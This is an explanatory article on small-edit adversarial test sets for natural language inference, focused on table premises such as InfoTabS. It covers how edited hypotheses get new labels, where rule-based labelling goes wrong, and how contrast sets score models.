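# Small edits that change the right answer: adversarial test sets for natural language inference and table reasoning

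## Natural language inference, tables as premises, and what a perturbation is

In natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognizing textual entailment, a system reads two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides what the premise, assumed to be true, implies about the hypothesis. The correct label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it leaves the matter open. The task seems to test fairly directly whether a system has understood a text. One way to check this is to change a word or even a character of the hypothesis, work out which label is now correct, and see whether the system gives that label. Since about 2018, researchers have built test sets from such edits, first for pairs of sentences and later for tables.

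*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known NLI dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people then chose a label. A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the one counted as correct when a model is scored. All five people agreed on 58% of these pairs, and on 2% no label got three votes.

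Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Bowman and colleagues pair "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The second sentence contradicts the first if both are about the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may be about different boats. SNLI mostly avoids this problem because both sentences in a pair describe the same photo. The boat sentences differ by only one word, though, and anyone who edits hypotheses has to decide whether both sentences describe the same event before assigning a label.

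### A table as premise

The premise can also be a table. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, use the Wikipedia info-box of *Breakfast in America*, an album by the band Supertramp:

| Breakfast in America | |
|---|---|
| Released | 29 March 1979 |
| Recorded | May–December 1978 |
| Length | 46:06 |
| Studio | The Village Recorder, Los Angeles |
| Genre | Pop, art rock, soft rock |
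| Producer | Peter Henderson, Supertramp |
| Label | A&M |

The left column holds the keys and the right column the values. "Breakfast in America is a pop album with a length of 46 minutes" is an entailment because it follows from the Genre and Length rows. "Breakfast in America was released at the end of 1979" is a contradiction because the table gives a release date in March 1979. "Breakfast in America has 6 tracks" is neutral because no row indicates the number of tracks.

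A statement can be true in the real world and still be neutral. Using the same table, Shankarampeta, Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training*, give the neutral label to "Supertramp is an English band", which is true but not settled by the table. They label "Breakfast in America is recorded in California" as an entailment, although the table never mentions California, because readers know that Los Angeles is there. The dataset that the table comes from allows readers to use common sense and widely known facts to reach a label, but not more specialized knowledge. The distinction is not sharp, since many people who know that Los Angeles is in California also know that Supertramp is English.

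A second convention, assumed when the dataset's examples were analysed, is that each row is complete, so a row of record labels names all of them. A hypothesis that credits *Breakfast in America* to a label not listed therefore contradicts the table. Without this assumption, it would be neutral.

### The InfoTabS dataset

That dataset is InfoTabS, which Gupta, Mehta and colleagues built from 2,540 Wikipedia info-boxes (*INFOTABS*, 2020). It has 23,738 table-hypothesis pairs, split almost equally among the three labels. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and for each table a worker wrote one sentence that was true given the table, one that was false and one that might be either. Most tables went to three workers, so they have nine hypotheses each. The instructions discouraged sentences that merely restated a row and trivial changes such as adding "not" or altering a number. Workers earned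 a bonus for sentences that drew on several rows. Judging a hypothesis often takes more than looking up a cell. In a sample from the development set, nearly half of the hypotheses required common sense or world knowledge, about twice the share in MultiNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs from many genres.

Later researchers built their test sets by using programs to make the discouraged changes, adding "not" or changing a number. A model trained on InfoTabS has probably seen few such simple contradictions.

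The training set has 16,538 pairs on 1,740 tables, and the development set, on which researchers tune their models, has 1,800 pairs on 200 tables. Each of the three test sets also has 1,800 pairs on 200 tables. The first, alpha-1, resembles the training data. For the second, alpha-2, experts reworded hypotheses so that entailments became contradictions and vice versa. The third, alpha-3, has tables on subjects absent from the training data, such as diseases and festivals. These tables are also longer, averaging 13.1 keys against 8.8.

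To measure human performance, Gupta and colleagues had five more workers label every development and test pair. The majority label matched the gold label in 79.33% of cases on alpha-3 and 84.04% on alpha-1, with the other sets in between. The gold label in InfoTabS is the one the sentence's writer intended, whereas in SNLI it is the one most readers chose. At least three of the five workers agreed on more than 93% of the pairs in every set, so in most of the cases counted as human errors, a majority chose the same label and it differed from the writer's. A model that scored well above 84% would have to be good at guessing what writers meant, and some gold labels are open to dispute even before a pair is edited.

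### Turning the table into text

Most models in the early studies belong to the family of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The usual choice for tables is RoBERTa, a 2019 variant trained more thoroughly. These models read a string of text, so researchers first have to flatten the table into one.

The simplest way to turn a table into text is to write one sentence per row with a fixed template, "The *key* of *title* are *value*". The first row of the example becomes "The Released of Breakfast in America are 29 March 1979", which is poor English. Neeraja, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Incorporating External Knowledge to Enhance Tabular Reasoning*, wrote better templates by hand for different types of value. Their template for dates, for example, is "*title* was *key* on *value*", which yields "Breakfast in America was released on 29 March 1979". They also added a sentence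 stating what kind of thing the table describes. The other common format lists pairs of key and value, as in "Released: 29 March 1979; Length: 46:06", with semicolons between rows and commas between several values of one key.

On ordinary test data the choice makes little difference. With RoBERTa-large, the crude template gave 74.88% accuracy on alpha-1, the better templates 75.29%, and the key and value pairs 75.06%.

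Length is a bigger problem, because RoBERTa accepts only a limited amount of text and the bottom rows of a table that exceeds the limit are lost. A model that never receives the decisive row tends to answer neutral, which is sensible given the text it received but wrong for the full table. Neeraja and colleagues therefore removed the rows that seemed irrelevant to the hypothesis. Their program matches each content word of the hypothesis with the most similar word in a row, using word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together). It then ranks the rows by total similarity and keeps the top four. This raised accuracy from 66.77% to 68.98% on alpha-3, which has long tables, but changed almost nothing on alpha-1. Shankarampeta and colleagues found that the four rows sometimes left out a vital one, so they also tried eight.

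The ranking used to remove rows depends on the words of the hypothesis, so editing the hypothesis can change which rows the model receives. A changed answer may then result mostly from row selection rather than from how the model processed the hypothesis.

### Fine-tuning a three-way classifier

During pre-training, RoBERTa learns to fill in hidden words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, the model receives the flattened table and the hypothesis together, with a special marker in front. It turns every item of the input into a vector, and the marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole pair. A small neural network on top converts this summary into three scores, one for each label. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the gold label gets the highest score more often. After training,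 the model always returns the label with the highest score, even when the sentence it receives is garbled.

Shankarampeta and colleagues use a variant closer to pre-training. They place a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and train the model to fill it with "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral or "No" for contradiction.

Training on tables is necessary. In *InfoTabS* (2020), a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SNLI reached 92.56% on the SNLI test set but only 53.55% on alpha-1, where a model that always gives the same label gets 33.33%. Fine-tuning on the InfoTabS training set gave the 74.88% already mentioned, about nine points below the human figure. The edits test whether a model with that score reads the table in the intended way.

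### Two edits, two ways to fail

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change that a person or program makes to an input to see how it affects the output. For example, the table entails the hypothesis "The album was released on 29 March 1979", and a perturbation could change one character of it in each of two places.

| Edited hypothesis | Correct label | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| The albun was released on 29 March 1979. | Entailment, as before | Label-preserving |
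| The album was released on 29 March 1978. | Contradiction | Label-flipping |

A label-preserving edit leaves the gold label as it was, and a label-flipping edit makes a different label correct. A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer after a label-preserving edit, for example from entailment for the original to neutral for "albun". It is undersensitive if it keeps its answer after a label-flipping edit, as when it still answers entailment for 1978. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) reports a case of undersensitivity in question answering. Asked which city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of Australia, the paper's model answered Melbourne with a probability of 0.63. When "Australia" was replaced with "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited", the model gave the same answer with a probability of 0.75.

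Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, put the two definitions formally. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to an input *x*, *O*(*x*) for the correct label, and *x*′ for the edited input. Then, for an input that the model originally got right:

- oversensitivity: *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*), but *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*);
- undersensitivity: *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*), but *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*).

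Chen and colleagues call the first kind of example fickle and the second obstinate. Other papers call models over-stable where Welbl and colleagues call them undersensitive. The condition that the original answer was right matters because a model can ignore the edit and still answer the edited example correctly. For example, a model might wrongly answer contradiction for the 1979 sentence and repeat that answer for the 1978 sentence, where it is correct. A model can also make an error that fits neither definition. If it changes its answer from entailment to neutral on the 1978 sentence, it has responded to the edit but is still wrong. Plain accuracy on an edited test set counts that as a mistake, but a measure of undersensitivity does not.

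Oversensitivity and undersensitivity need to be measured separately, because a program that answers entailment to everything is never oversensitive but is undersensitive to every edit that changes the right answer. Failure rates also depend on how failures are counted. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) tests each hypothesis with several logically equivalent rewordings and records a failure if at least one of them changes the label. This rate cannot fall as rewordings are added, so it is not comparable with a rate from one edit per hypothesis.

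Character edits and word edits serve different purposes in the test sets. Character edits mostly imitate typing errors. Shankarampeta and colleagues insert, delete, swap or replace random letters in random words, which turns "Peter Henderson produces only rock albums" into "Peter Henbgderson produces only rock albsums", and the label is supposed to stay the same. Their word edits replace a name, a place or a number, or add a negation, and most of these change the label of at least some hypotheses. The main exception is paraphrasing, which changes many words but is meant to leave every label the same.

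Digit edits fit both sides of this division. Changing 1979 to 1978 alters one character, as a typing error does, but it produces a different date, so researchers class it with the number edits. Such an edit does not always change the label. "Breakfast in America was released towards the end of 1979" is a contradiction, and Gupta, Bhat and colleagues list the version with 1989 as a contradiction too. Only a comparison with the table can show whether a one-digit change flips a hypothesis's label. Editing the premise can also change the label of an unchanged hypothesis. If someone changes the release month in the table to December, "released at the end of 1979" becomes an entailment. A table edited so that it no longer agrees with the real world is a counterfactual table.

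### Labels that leak from the hypothesis

A model can also get many labels right without comparing the hypothesis with the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used the term annotation artifacts for patterns that a dataset's writers leave behind and that give away the label. Crowd workers have to produce many sentences quickly, so they fall into habits. To write an entailment, they replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal"; to write a neutral sentence, they add a purpose or a cause; to write a contradiction, they use "not" or "nobody". These habits don't make any single example wrong, but across the dataset they make the words of the hypothesis correlate with the label. To measure how much the words give away, researchers train a hypothesis-only model, which sees the hypotheses and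 their labels but never a premise, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most frequent label. Since nobody can judge whether a sentence follows from a text without the text, any gain over that baseline comes from artifacts. *InfoTabS* adds a variant that keeps the full model but replaces the right premise with a randomly chosen table or the words "to be or not to be". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports such patterns in hypotheses written by language models too. A model that relies on artifacts will tend to be undersensitive to an edit like 1979 to 1978, which leaves the words that give away the label unchanged. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis is a less revealing test, because the artifact and the table then both indicate contradiction, and a model can give that label without having used the table.

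## How an edited hypothesis gets its new gold label

The safest way to get a new gold label for an edited hypothesis is to have a person compare the edited sentence with the premise. Experts did this when they made the alpha-2 test set of InfoTabS. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues had them change as few words as possible, for example by replacing "in" with "before" in a sentence about the century of an album's release.

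A program can edit thousands of hypotheses in minutes, much faster than people can label them. Researchers instead label these hypotheses with either a fixed rule, which gives the new label from the old label and the type of edit, or a system of logic, which derives it from how the new words relate to the old ones. Neither method checks the edited hypothesis against the premise, which causes most of the wrong labels.

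### Six rules for tables

Shankarampeta and colleagues applied six types of edit to hypotheses from the InfoTabS development set and alpha-1. For the edits to places, for instance, software found the place names in each sentence and replaced them with others from a list. These are the labels that the rules assign:

| Type of edit | Entailment becomes | Neutral becomes | Contradiction becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
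| Characters | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Paraphrase | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Location | Contradiction | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Number | Contradiction | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Person's name | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Negation | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment (workshop version only) |

The published paper has no rule for negating a contradiction, the case in the last cell. In an earlier workshop version, Shankarampeta and colleagues wrote that negation turns entailment into contradiction "and vice versa". Their example was "The album was released on 29 March 1978", which the *Breakfast in America* table contradicts. Adding "not" makes it an entailment. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues also label a negated contradiction as an entailment.

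One of the published paper's test sets also requires this rule because it combines two edits, first changing a number and then adding a negation. The first edit turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, so the second edit negates a contradiction. After both edits, the paper's example reads "The album was not released on 29 March 346", which is clearly true.

### Where the rules go wrong

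The character rule works only if a reader can still tell what the original word was. That is possible with "albsums", but not with digits, where a typing error produces another valid number. If "46 minutes" becomes "49 minutes", the table contradicts the hypothesis and the reader can't tell that 46 was meant. Shankarampeta and colleagues suspected that digit changes like this caused some of the wrong labels they found in a set combining number and character edits. Names can also be ambiguous. In one of their examples, Peter Henderson becomes "Petqr Henkerson". Most readers would see a misspelling, but Henkerson could be another person's surname, in which case the name rule would apply.

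Paraphrasing keeps the label if the new sentence means exactly the same as the old one. The paper's example rewrites "in the last half of 1979" as "in the second part of 1979". Both versions contradict the table, which dates the recording to May–December 1978. If the hypothesis said 1978 instead, the paraphrase might change the label, because an album begun in May was not, strictly speaking, recorded in the last half of the year, but some readers would accept "the second part".

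The number rule has a more serious problem. It changes every entailment to a contradiction, which is right when the hypothesis states an exact value, because any other value is then wrong, but can fail when it states a limit. The album's length is 46:06, so the table entails that it is less than 50 minutes long. Changing 50 to 90 keeps the hypothesis true, but the rule labels it a contradiction. Shankarampeta and colleagues illustrate their combined edits with a change from "less than 60 minutes" to "less than 40 minutes". The rule gives the right label there only because 40 minutes is below the album's real length. If the edit had changed 60 to 50, the correct label would still have been entailment.

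For contradictions, they argue that a randomly chosen number is very unlikely to be the correct one, so a false statement stays false. Again, this holds only for exact values. A false "less than 40 minutes" becomes true if 40 is replaced with any number larger than the album's length in minutes, such as 50, 90 or 300.

Neutral hypotheses don't always stay neutral after an edit, either. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues label "Most of Breakfast in America was recorded in the last month of 1978" neutral because the table doesn't break the recording down by month. If a program changes the year to 1985, the sentence contradicts the table. They didn't edit neutral hypotheses at all, reasoning that a predictable label often requires changing the table too.

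The location rule assumes that the new place excludes the old one. The program therefore swaps cities for cities and countries for countries, so it wouldn't replace Los Angeles with the United States and leave a true sentence true. But if the hypothesis is "The album was not recorded in London", replacing London with Paris doesn't change the label. Place names in titles are also a problem. Shankarampeta and colleagues change "Breakfast in America" to "Breakfast in Wales" in an entailed hypothesis and label the result neutral, because the table has no information about anything called *Breakfast in Wales*. Their location rule would label it a contradiction.

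The rule for negation is more reliable, at least when the negation reverses the whole sentence. If the premise makes a statement true, it makes the denial false, and vice versa. If it leaves the statement open, the denial is open too. All three cells in the negation row therefore follow from the definitions of the labels. But inserting "not" doesn't always deny the whole sentence. "Some of the album's genres are kinds of rock" and "Some of the album's genres are not kinds of rock" are both entailments, because the table lists pop next to art rock and soft rock.

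### Does a new name mean contradiction or neutral?

The name rule conflicts with earlier work by Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, who hold that replacing a named entity in an entailed hypothesis with a random entity of the same type produces a contradiction. Shankarampeta and colleagues label the edited hypothesis neutral, because it and the table mention different people. Both papers use the same dataset, and Vivek Gupta is an author of both.

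For the album's table, the two rules give different labels to "John Doe produced Breakfast in America", which was edited from "Peter Henderson produced Breakfast in America". The right label depends on what readers assume about the table and what they assume the hypothesis is about.

The first assumption is that each row is complete. The Producer row names only Peter Henderson and Supertramp, so under this assumption the sentence about John Doe is a contradiction. If the row may be incomplete, he could be a third producer and the sentence is neutral. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues adopted this convention for their analysis but note that it need not hold in general.

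The location rule relies on completeness too. "Breakfast in America is recorded in Florida" contradicts the table only if the band didn't also use a studio in Florida. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*. Their table is about the comic *Case Closed* and names Shogakukan Asia as its English-language publisher. They edit a hypothesis to say that Shogakukan UK published the English version, count this as a location edit and label it a contradiction. Comics often have different English-language publishers in different countries, so the label would be neutral unless the row is assumed to be complete. The edit could also be read as a change of name, which would be neutral by the reasoning behind the name rule.

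Even a complete table can't determine the label if the hypothesis is about something else. Bowman and colleagues raised this problem with their example of boats in the Pacific and the Atlantic. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) uses the term reference determinacy for the assumption that premise and hypothesis are about the same events and the same people or things. Labellers usually make this assumption, which keeps labels consistent but also leads them to label pairs as contradictions or entailments when the two sentences, read separately, would probably be about different events. The paper adds a fourth label, ambiguous, for pairs where it makes sense to ask whether the sentences share a reference but there is no clear answer. Its examples include pairs that a model labelled as contradictions but the paper labels as ambiguous, neutral or entailment.

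People seem to make this assumption naturally. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Their premises include abstract prose from government documents, with no photo to show what both sentences describe, and they doubted that anyone could write explicit rules about shared reference that untrained workers would understand. To their surprise, this was not a major issue, and agreement among the workers was high.

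For tables, the assumption of shared reference favours contradiction. Shankarampeta and colleagues change a sentence about Supertramp to "James released an album which lasted less than 40 minutes" and label it neutral. The sentence would be false if it had to be about the album in the table, because it names the wrong artist, but the table has no information about an album James may have made himself. The name rule in effect drops the assumption whenever a name changes, which sometimes gives odd results. "John Doe's album was recorded in 731" is neutral under the rule, although InfoTabS permits the use of common sense, and a reader can use it to conclude that nobody recorded an album in 731.

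The rule works better on tables about people. Nearly half of the tables in the development set and alpha-1 are about a person or a musician. A hypothesis about such a table usually has the person's name as its subject, so changing the name makes it about somebody the table never mentions. Neutral is then the natural label, which may be why a human evaluator accepted 97 of 100 sampled labels for name edits. "Breakfast in Wales" is a similar case, since "America" is part of the album's title and changing it changes what the sentence is about. In "recorded in California", however, the place only describes the album, so the sentence is still about the same album after the edit. The label therefore depends less on whether the program replaced a person or a place than on whether the replaced words identify the subject or describe it, and a list of names and places doesn't contain that information.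 When Gupta, Pandya and colleagues reused the edits, they left out names and kept the other five types.

The negation rule also depends on shared reference. Assuming shared reference, "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradicts the premise about the Pacific, so the rule should change the label of its denial to entailment. That label is correct if the denial is about the same boat, as in "The boat did not sink in the Atlantic Ocean". It is wrong for the ordinary denial, "No boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", because a sinking in the Pacific doesn't rule out another in the Atlantic.

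### Limits and the direction of a change

The number rule fails predictably on limits, and Gupta, Bhat and colleagues used this to control the labels. Suppose the table gives a value *v* and the hypothesis says that the value is over *n*. Lowering *n* cannot make a true hypothesis false, because *v* also exceeds any number smaller than *n*. Raising *n* cannot make a false hypothesis true. For "under", the directions are reversed. This property, that changing the number in one direction can change the label in only one direction, is called monotonicity. Dates work the same way, with later dates counting as larger numbers.

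| Word before the number | A larger number preserves | A smaller number preserves |
|---|---|---|
| over, more than, after | Contradiction | Entailment |
| under, less than, before | Entailment | Contradiction |

The change from "less than 50 minutes" to "less than 90 minutes" falls under the second row. It preserves entailment whatever the table contains, so the number rule always mislabels it.

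Monotonicity can guarantee that an edit preserves a label, but not that it flips one. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues use a table for the film *Bridesmaids*, which lasts 125 minutes, and the false hypothesis that its running time is over 3 hours. Raising the number to 4 hours must leave the hypothesis false. Lowering it to two and a half hours also leaves it false, but lowering it to 2 hours makes it true. Someone has to check the film's length to know whether a lower number flips the label. The researchers found that halving or doubling the number was enough to flip the label in most cases, and they corrected the rest by hand.

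A limit can also move after the test set is finished. The *Case Closed* table from Gupta, Pandya and colleagues gives the comic's run as "May 9, 2018 - present". They label "has run over 5 years" as an entailment and the edited "has run over 10 years" as a contradiction. If "present" means today's date, the second label will have to change in May 2028.

When a hypothesis contains an exact value such as a year, turning an entailment into a contradiction is easy, because a program can replace the correct year with almost any other. Turning a contradiction into an entailment is harder, because the program must find the one correct year in the table. It must also match the words of the hypothesis to the correct row, so that it doesn't put the recording date into a sentence about the release. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues considered this too difficult to automate without detailed annotation linking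 expressions in the hypothesis to facts in the table, so an expert labelled all their edits from contradiction to entailment by hand.

The easier direction, making a true hypothesis false, also has exceptions. Rows often hold several values, and a random replacement can be another correct one. For example, if the row lists both art rock and soft rock, "Art rock is one of the album's genres" remains true when "soft rock" replaces "art rock".

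### Deriving the label with natural logic

Monotonicity applies to ordinary words as well as to numbers. Every dog is an animal, so "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running". The direction reverses after "all", so "All animals are running" entails "All dogs are running". Natural logic, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, works out such inferences from the words of a sentence, without first translating it into formulas. *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) uses natural logic to edit hypotheses and derive their labels. It uses Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning's version, which treats two expressions *x* and *y* as sets and defines seven possible relations between them.

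| Relation | Example | Meaning | Label, if *x* is the premise and *y* the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | mommy, mother | The sets are the same | Entailment |
| Forward entailment | bird, animal | *x* is a part of *y* | Entailment |
| Reverse entailment | animal, bird | *y* is a part of *x* | Neutral |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | No overlap, and together they cover everything | Contradiction |
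| Alternation | bird, dog | No overlap, but other things exist | Contradiction |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | They overlap and together cover everything | Neutral |
| Independence | red, weak | Any other case | Neutral |

The labels in the last column apply to whole sentences, where the sets contain situations instead of animals. Zheng and Zhu work through a derivation with the premise "All the kids run" and the hypothesis "All the boys sleep", changing one word at a time.

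1. Replace "kids" with "boys". Boys are a part of kids, so the relation between the words is reverse entailment. Because "kids" comes after "all", the relation between the sentences is the opposite, forward entailment: if all the kids run, all the boys run.
2. Replace "run" with "sleep". Nobody does both at once, so the words are related by alternation. This position doesn't reverse anything, and "All the boys run" and "All the boys sleep" are also related by alternation.
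3. Combine the two steps. The situations in which all the kids run are a part of those in which all the boys run, and these don't overlap with the situations in which all the boys sleep. The premise and the hypothesis therefore can't both be true, and the label is contradiction.

The second step relies on shared reference, since the boys might run in the morning and sleep at night. It also assumes that there are boys among the kids, because in most systems of formal logic a statement about all the boys is true if there are none.

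When they edit an existing pair, Zheng and Zhu compare the old hypothesis *H* with the new one, *H\**. Each label change has a condition, but it is not always sufficient.

| Old and new label | Condition | Does the new label follow without the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment to entailment | *H* entails *H\** | Yes |
| Contradiction to contradiction | *H\** entails *H* | Yes |
| Neutral to neutral | *H\** entails *H* | No |
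| Entailment to contradiction | *H* entails the denial of *H\** | Yes |
| Contradiction to entailment | The denial of *H\** entails *H* | Yes |
| Entailment to neutral | *H* entails neither *H\** nor its denial | No |

The four reliable cases are chains of entailments. For example, if the premise entails *H* and *H* rules out *H\**, the premise also rules out *H\**. In the other two cases, the entailments don't guarantee the new label. The album's table leaves open whether the album has 6 tracks, so "The album has 6 tracks" is neutral. "The album has 6 tracks and is 20 minutes long" entails that sentence, which meets the condition for keeping the neutral label, but the Length row makes the new sentence false. The change from entailment to neutral fails for a similar reason. The table entails "The album was released in 1979", which doesn't by itself settle whether the release was in March.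 But the table gives the month as March, so "The album was released in March 1979" is an entailment, not neutral.

These gaps matter less for short premises. One of Zheng and Zhu's premises describes a woman in "a nice big hat", and they change the hypothesis to mention a straw hat. The premise doesn't mention the material, so the correct label is neutral. A table with ten rows contains far more information that could settle what the old hypothesis left open. Zheng and Zhu also never turn contradictions into neutral pairs, because a contradiction in these datasets may rest only on the convention about shared events, and they never try to turn a neutral pair into an entailment or a contradiction. In their experiments, crowd workers checked whether the successful examples had the intended labels.

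Negating a contradicted hypothesis turns it into an entailment by logic alone, whereas Gupta, Bhat and colleagues needed an expert with the table to make that change. For example, one premise has a little boy riding a yellow bicycle, and the edited hypothesis is "It is false that the boy's bike is blue". This method doesn't require finding the true colour, but it produces only sentences that contain a negation. Replacing "blue" with "yellow" avoids the negation but requires checking the premise.

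### When readers disagree about the label

All these methods except a fresh human judgement start from the old gold label, which readers often disagree about. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues published the votes of the five people who checked each InfoTabS pair. The votes for the two sets that Shankarampeta and colleagues later edited are given below. The brackets show the share of cases in which the majority's choice matched the gold label.

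| Readers who chose the same label | Development set | Alpha-1 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 605 pairs (91%) | 922 pairs (94%) |
| Four | 601 pairs (88%) | 533 pairs (86%) |
| Three | 469 pairs (75%) | 292 pairs (63%) |
| No majority | 116 pairs | 45 pairs |

All five readers agreed on about a third of the development set and half of alpha-1. When only three agreed on an alpha-1 pair, they rejected the writer's label more than a third of the time. For 114 pairs across the two sets, all five readers chose the same label, but it differed from the gold label. Those gold labels are probably mistakes, or depend on something only the writer had in mind.

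A rule passes such problems on to the edited hypothesis. Suppose a writer meant a sentence about a city as an entailment, but all five readers judged it neutral given the table. The location rule replaces the city and labels the result a contradiction, although the same readers would probably still call it neutral. A model that answers neutral both times then counts as undersensitive, even though it gave the answer most people would give.

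Five votes can't show whether annotators split because some were careless or because people would disagree however many voted. Some disagreements do look permanent. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that John is a tall person. If the table gives his height as six feet, they consider the hypothesis a matter of opinion, so its label is neutral. If the table gives eight feet, they consider it common sense, so the label is entailment. The label changes somewhere between the two heights, and there is no reason to expect readers to agree where.

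Small edits often produce hypotheses whose correct label is debatable. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues propose changing "end" to "start" in the hypothesis that *Breakfast in America* came out at the end of 1979, and they expect the label to change from contradiction to entailment. But the album came out on 29 March, which many readers would not call the start of the year. For them, the edited hypothesis is still false.

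Having a person assign the new label reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues had three annotators edit tables by hand to flip labels and then check one another's work. They put the accuracy of the labels at 88% for tables from the training set and 87% for those from alpha-1. A stricter remedy is to edit only hypotheses whose gold label all five readers had chosen, which would leave 1,413 of the 3,583 pairs in the development set and alpha-1 combined.

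## Test sets edited by hand

Hand-edited test sets are small because editing and labelling each hypothesis takes minutes, but they avoid most of the labelling errors that fixed rules produce. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the creators of every new language dataset should add such edits to its test set.

### Gaps that training and test data share

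Researchers usually collect one dataset and split it at random into a training part and a test part, so the habits of its writers appear in both. In SNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples in either part, although they often occur in contradictions. Entailments about cats are possible, but the crowd workers wrote very few. A model that uses "cat" as a sign of contradiction therefore loses almost no accuracy on the test set. More data from the same kind of workers would have the same gap.

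Gardner and colleagues describe a classifier as dividing the space of possible inputs into regions, one per label, that meet at a decision boundary. If the test items leave large gaps in this space, a model can draw a boundary that is far too simple and still label every item correctly. Language varies too much for anyone to fill all the gaps, so an expert instead takes one test item, called the pivot, and writes a few very similar items, most with a different gold label. These neighbours form a contrast set. The correct boundary passes between the pivot and the neighbours with different labels, and the model's answers show whether its own boundary does too.

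Formally, a contrast set for an input *x* is any sample of inputs *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) < *ε*, together with their correct labels, where *d* measures distance and *ε* is small. In practice, Gardner and colleagues let experts judge which edits are small and which neighbours are worth writing, rather than calculating distances. The edit should change the correct label but keep any artifacts of the original, so that a model relying on those artifacts gives the old answer, which is now wrong. Contrast sets thus test for undersensitivity, whereas the adversarial examples common in earlier research test for oversensitivity, since they change the model's answer without changing the correct label.

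### Scoring whole groups

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test set has 50 entailed and 50 contradicted hypotheses, and its writers used a general word such as "animal" or "person" in 40 of the entailments but only 10 of the contradictions. A model that uses only the hypothesis, answering "entailment" if it contains such a word and "contradiction" otherwise, would get 40 right in each half, or 80% overall. It would score about the same on a second test set by the same writers.

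An expert now edits each hypothesis to flip its label, without adding or removing a general word. If the premise is about two dogs running through a field, "The animals are outdoors" becomes "The animals are indoors". The model gives the same answers as before on all 100 hypotheses, so it is now wrong on the 80 it originally got right and right on the 20 it got wrong.

Accuracy on the edited hypotheses is therefore 20%, but even this overstates the model's ability, because those 20 correct answers are accidents. Gardner and colleagues use a stricter score, contrast consistency, which is the share of groups in which the model labels every item correctly. In their experiments, each group includes the original. A group counts only if *f*(*z*) = *O*(*z*) for every item *z* in it, where *f* is the model's answer and *O* is the correct label, as before.

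| Invented model | Originals | Edited versions | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the artifact | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Always answers entailment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Makes unrelated errors on 10% of items | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A model that never changes its answer gets a group score of zero, however accurate it is on the originals. Unlike a measure of undersensitivity, the group score also penalizes a model that changes its answer to another wrong label.

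Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. None of them is a standard NLI dataset, but several pose similar problems. NLVR2, for example, asks whether a sentence is true of two photos. Each model was at or near the best available in 2020, and these four results are all accuracies:

| Dataset and task | Originals | Edited versions | Whole group right | Edits per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
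| NLVR2: is the sentence true of the photos? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% | 2.1 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | 4.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is a statement for or against a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1 |

The group scores are hard to compare with one another, because a larger group gives a model more chances to fail. Each can instead be compared with the score that unrelated errors would produce. For IMDb, that score is 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, almost the same as the measured 77.8%, so the group score adds little to the two accuracies. For BoolQ, with nearly five edits per group, unrelated errors would leave only about 17% of the groups fully correct if all groups were the same size. The measured 59% suggests that the model handles some passages well and makes most of its mistakes on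 the others. A model that relied purely on artifacts would score far below the calculated figure, as the invented model does with 0% instead of 16%.

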